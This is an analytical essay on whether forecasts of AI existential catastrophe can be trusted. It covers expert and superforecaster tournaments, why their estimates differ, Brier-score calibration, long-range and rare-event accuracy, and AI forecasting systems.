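The tournament participants debated for months, but their views did not converge much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, who discussed only AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 were concerned about AI risk, and all of them were experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that considers AI one of the most important risks.

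Before eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Afterwards, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The 20% forecast used a much narrower definition than the safety leaders' 25%, so comparing the two numbers directly understates how high the 20% is. The narrower definition covered extinction and any collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count. One critic from the concerned side estimated that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential risk they saw in AI.

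#### Explanations that didn't hold up

Lack of effort seems unlikely to explain the disagreement in the smaller project, where the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. It may have been more of a problem in the 2022 tournament, where participants complained of careless answers. One described forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

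Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The project estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Sceptics would become more worried if such an ability were found, and the concerned group would become less worried if it weren't.

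#### Slow change or sudden change

The groups largely agreed about the technology. Sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 at 90%, and concerned participants put it at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

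The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics spread their probability over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. The forecasts were closer partly because the question covered a broader list of outcomes, so they don't show that the sceptics expect extinction eventually.

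The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that an AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from cases in which species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, like the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations.

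The concerned group arguably had to rely on argument, because nobody can demonstrate an unprecedented event in advance. Sceptics would reply that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong. This dispute is about how to reason, which helps explain why evidence about AI changed so few people's minds.

### Weighing the causes of the gaps

#### Selection

A group's forecast depends heavily on how its members were selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in an earlier survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Self-selection is the obvious explanation, but other differences could also have contributed. The Harvard survey changed the question slightly, offered ranges instead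 of a free answer, and took place more than two years later.

Selection affects the more formal exercises as well. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have been more worried because they knew more about the risks, or they may have studied the risks because they were already worried. Selection is even clearer among the safety leaders, since few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible. The 22-person project chose participants because they disagreed, so its 20% and 0.12% describe the two ends of a debate rather than the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

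#### Expertise

Technical knowledge of AI alone can't account for safety specialists' high estimates, because AI researchers have that knowledge too and aren't among the most worried groups. Their median was 5%, for a much broader event than the one the tournament's AI experts put at 3%.

There are reasonable arguments for favoring either the superforecasters' knowledge or the AI experts'. A forecast of AI takeover is partly a forecast of conflict between AI and governments, armies and companies, and superforecasters have more practice at judging conflicts. But most educated people know enough politics to make a sensible guess about a war, while in 2022 few people outside the field could judge how quickly AI would improve. One superforecaster in the tournament said that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as hype, and guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views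 of how powerful AI would become this century. In a later survey, the superforecasters raised their median forecast of extinction from AI from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

Expected AI dates explain less of the gaps in risk estimates between today's groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. Superforecasters gave 2047. The safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, as was Metaculus's in June 2026, though the panel, the safety leaders and Metaculus each used a different definition. Among the safety leaders, the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was only −0.25,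 so the dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

#### Incentives

Surveys like the one of AI researchers don't score answers, so respondents lose nothing by giving a careless or dramatic figure. The tournament offered rewards, and the superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the superforecasters' median. The experts who did best on this measure also gave much lower estimates than other experts.

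This could mean that more careful forecasters see less danger, or that people with unusually high estimates are worse at guessing what a mostly unworried crowd will say. Either way, better incentives are unlikely to close the gap, because the experts and superforecasters in the tournament faced the same rewards and their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of eight.

#### Wording

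Wording can't explain much of the difference between the tournament's two groups on the matched questions, since both groups answered the same ones. On other questions, it can have a very large effect. In a tournament-related survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% with one version of the question and one in 15 million with another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they gave different examples. The size of the gap suggests that few respondents had a settled opinion about the risk.

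Even a professional panel can have less obvious problems. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and its report after readers objected to how the post presented a question on the speed of AI progress that involved predicting other people's judgments.

Experts may also be influenced by the material that comes with a question. The tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the 10% estimates in the documentation because they saw those as the most extreme respectable opinion. Metaculus users face a similar pressure when they can see the current community prediction. Someone who would have answered 10% on a blank survey may feel that 5% is already bold when the page shows 2%.

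## Whether accuracy on short-range questions justifies trust in long-range ones

Superforecasters and the users of sites like Metaculus have good records on ordinary questions. Those records are the main reason to take their forecasts of AI catastrophe more seriously than anyone else's guesses. The argument has four premises:

1. These forecasters are accurate on questions that resolve within months.
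2. They are accurate on questions about AI.
3. Their accuracy carries over to questions that resolve decades later.
4. It also carries over to very unlikely events that have never happened.

A 2% forecast of near-total human extinction deserves about as much trust as a 2% forecast on an election if forecasters are accurate on short-range questions and that accuracy carries over to AI, long horizons and unprecedented events. The evidence of accuracy is good for short-range questions, mixed for AI, thin for long horizons and almost absent for unprecedented events.

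### Accuracy on ordinary questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30 of 100 events happen, someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are likely.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, measures both abilities. Suppose a forecaster makes N forecasts, of which nₖ are at probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of those events happen. The score then splits into two parts:

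Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The Brier score, for which lower is better, can be split into two parts. The first is the calibration error, and the second measures how badly the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

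A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be ranked against each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines accuracy in its 2022 tournament, in which 38 of 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

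However, individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecasts didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. So these forecasters know more than the public, but they were accurate partly because the world usually changes slowly, which is little help in forecasting a sudden break with the past.

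### Accuracy on AI questions

Metaculus analysed all its resolved AI questions and reported a Brier score of 0.207 for the community prediction on 64 yes/no questions. The older Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Both are better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, but that score is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions resolved YES, someone who answered 30% on all of them would have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

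Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated community prediction, which still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or a quantity. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "Will the answer be below x?" The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range.

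Accuracy on AI questions also seems to depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast is made. The community prediction scored 0.205 one month before resolution (40 questions), 0.240 six months before (21 questions) and 0.254 a year before (13 questions), where lower is better. The year-ahead score is no better than a coin flip. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 a year ahead, so the community prediction's poor result could come from chance or from the way Metaculus combined the forecasts.

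#### Who underestimated AI progress

The tournament's resolved questions include four on AI performance. Three are about standard tests of language models, and the fourth is about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
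| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

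The superforecasters and the experts both expected too much progress in green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts were further off in both areas. In 2024, green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

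The pattern continued after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

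The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

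#### What these mistakes imply about risk

Someone who underestimates AI progress will probably underestimate the risk too, but perhaps not by much. Even when the expert panel assumed rapid progress, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only doubled.

Forecasters have also predicted AI's effects on society better than its abilities. According to Todd, most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe requires both a capable AI and a drastic effect on the world, and these forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI's abilities and a decent but short record of predicting its effects.

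#### Accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether accurate forecasters in the tournament agreed about long-term risk. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

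A reader who trusted only the participants most accurate on short-range questions would still not know whether to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% for extinction from AI. A weak link between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts could have gone unnoticed, since there were only 38 short-range questions and the groups' average accuracy was very similar.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts' record on AI will look even better, but that wouldn't show that they are right about extinction.

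### Accuracy over decades

Forecasts on any one Metaculus question tend to become more accurate as it nears resolution. But when questions with different lifetimes were compared, Metaculus showed no clear trend, and on PredictionBook, an older site where people record predictions, long-running questions received more accurate forecasts than short ones.

The better scores on long-range questions probably reflect which questions people ask. If only 5% of long-range questions resolve as YES, a forecaster who always says 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.048, where lower is better. If half of short-range questions resolve as YES, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first forecaster looks much more accurate but knows no more about the future.

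How far ahead forecasts remain useful is also hard to estimate. One method is to fit a curve to past errors and find the point at which forecasts become no better than guesses. For public Metaculus data, one plausible curve puts that point at about 75 days and another at 3.6 years. Most of the forecasts were made only months before the answer was known, so there is little data to show which curve is better.

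*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on Metaculus for which forecasts made five years before resolution could be scored. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of both Metaculus and PredictionBook overestimated the chance of YES, and that this bias seemed to grow with the time to resolution. If the bias extends to questions about 2100, forecasts of catastrophe are too high. But the data come from ordinary questions, and forecasts of extinction may be pushed down because nobody could collect a reward for predicting it correctly.

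#### Why old predictions are hard to score

Researchers could score predictions made decades ago instead of waiting for current ones to resolve. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that little could be learned. Many of the predictions were too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could mean a chess program or something far more general. Few predictions came with probabilities, and few studies had a simple baseline for comparison.

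Muehlhauser considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work the closest to what is needed. But most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead.

#### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best long-range evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024), which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

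The next table gives average Brier scores over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. The last column shows the approximate score of someone who knew in advance how often such changes would happen and gave every case that probability.

| Subject | Specialists | Other participants | Knowing only the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

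"Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics" (Tetlock et al., 2023) compared specialists with generalists on forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes up to 25 years ahead. Both groups were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such events happen overall, so some long-range forecasting is possible. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, and errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time for borders than for proliferation.

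These results don't transfer easily to AI catastrophe. The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. More importantly, the nuclear specialists' advantage came almost entirely from picking out the right countries, such as Pakistan and North Korea. They were only slightly better calibrated, with an error of 0.002 against 0.003 for the others. A forecast of human extinction doesn't involve choosing among countries, so its value depends entirely on whether the probability is right.

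Participants also had to answer in steps of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% and someone who put it at 4% would both have answered zero, so the study can't show whether people can judge risks of that size decades ahead.

Long-range forecasts also require people to compound risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ for the chance of at least one event in T years, given a constant yearly chance f. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 63% over a century, but people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. A forecaster could therefore estimate next year's risk accurately and still give a figure for 2100 that is far too low.

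### Testing forecasts of very unlikely events

Calibration on common events doesn't show whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Researchers would need many forecasts of rare events to test this.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of N independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be 0.99ᴺ. By the usual statistical standard, researchers reject the forecasts if that chance is below 5%, which requires

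N > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So they would need 299 questions without a single occurrence. The number rises quickly for smaller forecasts:

| Forecast for each event | Questions needed if none of the events happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even 299 questions may not be enough. If the true risk of each event is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one happens, in which case the 1% forecasts would pass the test despite being ten times too high. Metaculus had only 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI at the time of its analysis. Many AI questions also depend on the same progress, as the tournament's four did, so 299 of them would amount to far fewer independent tests.

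Forecasts that are too low are easier to detect, provided the events happen. Suppose someone gives 100 independent events a 0.1% chance each and two happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of at least two happening was only about 0.5%.

A single rare event can also change which forecasters look best. The specialists' advantage disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the old forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, but grew when they rescored them as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons.

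*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show that ordinary forecasting scores are a poor measure of skill at predicting rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% confident that the other forecaster would score better.

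Those numbers apply when the two people answer different questions, so differences in luck obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. That is far fewer questions, but still many more than any human forecaster has on record.

### No reference class and no tested theory

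The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for any particular probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster could try to justify a probability in three ways.

The most common way to justify a probability estimate is to use the frequency of an outcome in a set of similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this with past accidents. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but different reasonable choices might change an insurer's estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

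A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and nuclear test data help them estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some people estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but these comparisons rest on weak assumptions and don't address loss of control.

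Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record justifies trust in their judgment on a new question only if that question resembles the old ones. For example, few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They also argued that if anyone uses the tournament's estimates at all, the superforecasters' should get more weight than the AI experts', because experts have done worse in past research. Evidence from the questions that have since resolved weakens this argument. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were clearly better on AI.

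#### The case for using the numbers anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. They also oppose restricting AI development and say restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

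A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to act on some view of the danger, even if no official writes down a probability. Doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the government can't reduce it at a reasonable cost. The alternatives to a crowd forecast include an adviser's intuition, a historical analogy and the assumption that life will go on as usual, and none has a better record on unprecedented events.

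Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a political principle and doesn't make the risk any smaller. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could put the burden on the companies.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the policy's cost. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a tenth of humanity dying from, for instance, 2% to 1.98%, a relative reduction of one hundredth.

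| Cost of the measure | Cost per expected life saved if the risk is 2% | If the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6,100 | $1.2 million |
| $1 trillion | $6.1 million | $1.2 billion |

Many governments would consider the cheap measure worthwhile at either level of risk. The decision on the expensive one depends on which level is correct, and no track record can establish that. The calculation also requires knowing how much the measure would reduce the risk, which is at least as hard to forecast.

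The need for an estimate justifies using long-range forecasts cautiously, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. A single percentage also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Someone who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%. A reader could mistake this for a careful estimate that the risk is close to 5%.

### AI forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be distinguished statistically from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. About nine months earlier, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over GPT-4.5, the best model at the time.

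Software generates some of the benchmark's questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Manifold. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which often require more judgment.

The superforecasters may still have been better than a system described as "indistinguishable" from them. The test of whether the superforecasters were better gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real human lead remained quite possible.

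Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute had to extrapolate from those forecasts to compare them with systems answering questions two years later, and it acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

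The AI systems may also have relied on other people's forecasts. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any entrant on ForecastBench had improved on those prices. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the market price. No forecaster tested, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably done better after allowing for the number tested.

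These objections are weaker now than they were in July. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) could also cite AI's results in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

#### Which premises this strengthens

The benchmark results support only the premise about short-range accuracy. They show that people can now get superforecaster-quality forecasts without being superforecasters, and that making such forecasts doesn't require any uniquely human ability.

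Benchmarks that compare AI forecasters with superforecasters don't show whether an AI's forecasts about AI can be trusted, because superforecasters are a poor standard on that subject. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A human and an AI that make the same mistake about AI progress would look equally skilled on a benchmark with few questions about it.

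The results also do not directly support the AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on the Forecasting Research Institute's risk dashboard. The dashboard uses general-purpose models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. The institute also found, around late 2025, that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and forecasts of AI risk often depend on conditions such as how fast AI improves.

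AI forecasters could, however, make rare events much easier to study. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At that price, 299 forecasts would cost about $2,400, and the 100,000 in the revised thought experiment would cost $800,000. No human team could realistically make that many forecasts, though researchers would still have to write the questions and wait for them to resolve.

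Researchers could test AI's long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by asking it about past events, but it is difficult to stop the AI from using knowledge of what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched superforecasters, concludes that none of the tests it covers was rigorous enough to rule out such leaks or statistical noise.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying another approach with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can change one decision in a saved game and replay it many times to see how often a rare outcome occurs and what makes it more likely. An AI that correctly estimated a 1% chance of collapse in *Freeciv* would show a skill that nobody can test on human extinction. However, the game has fixed rules, and its designers already know every way a civilisation can end.
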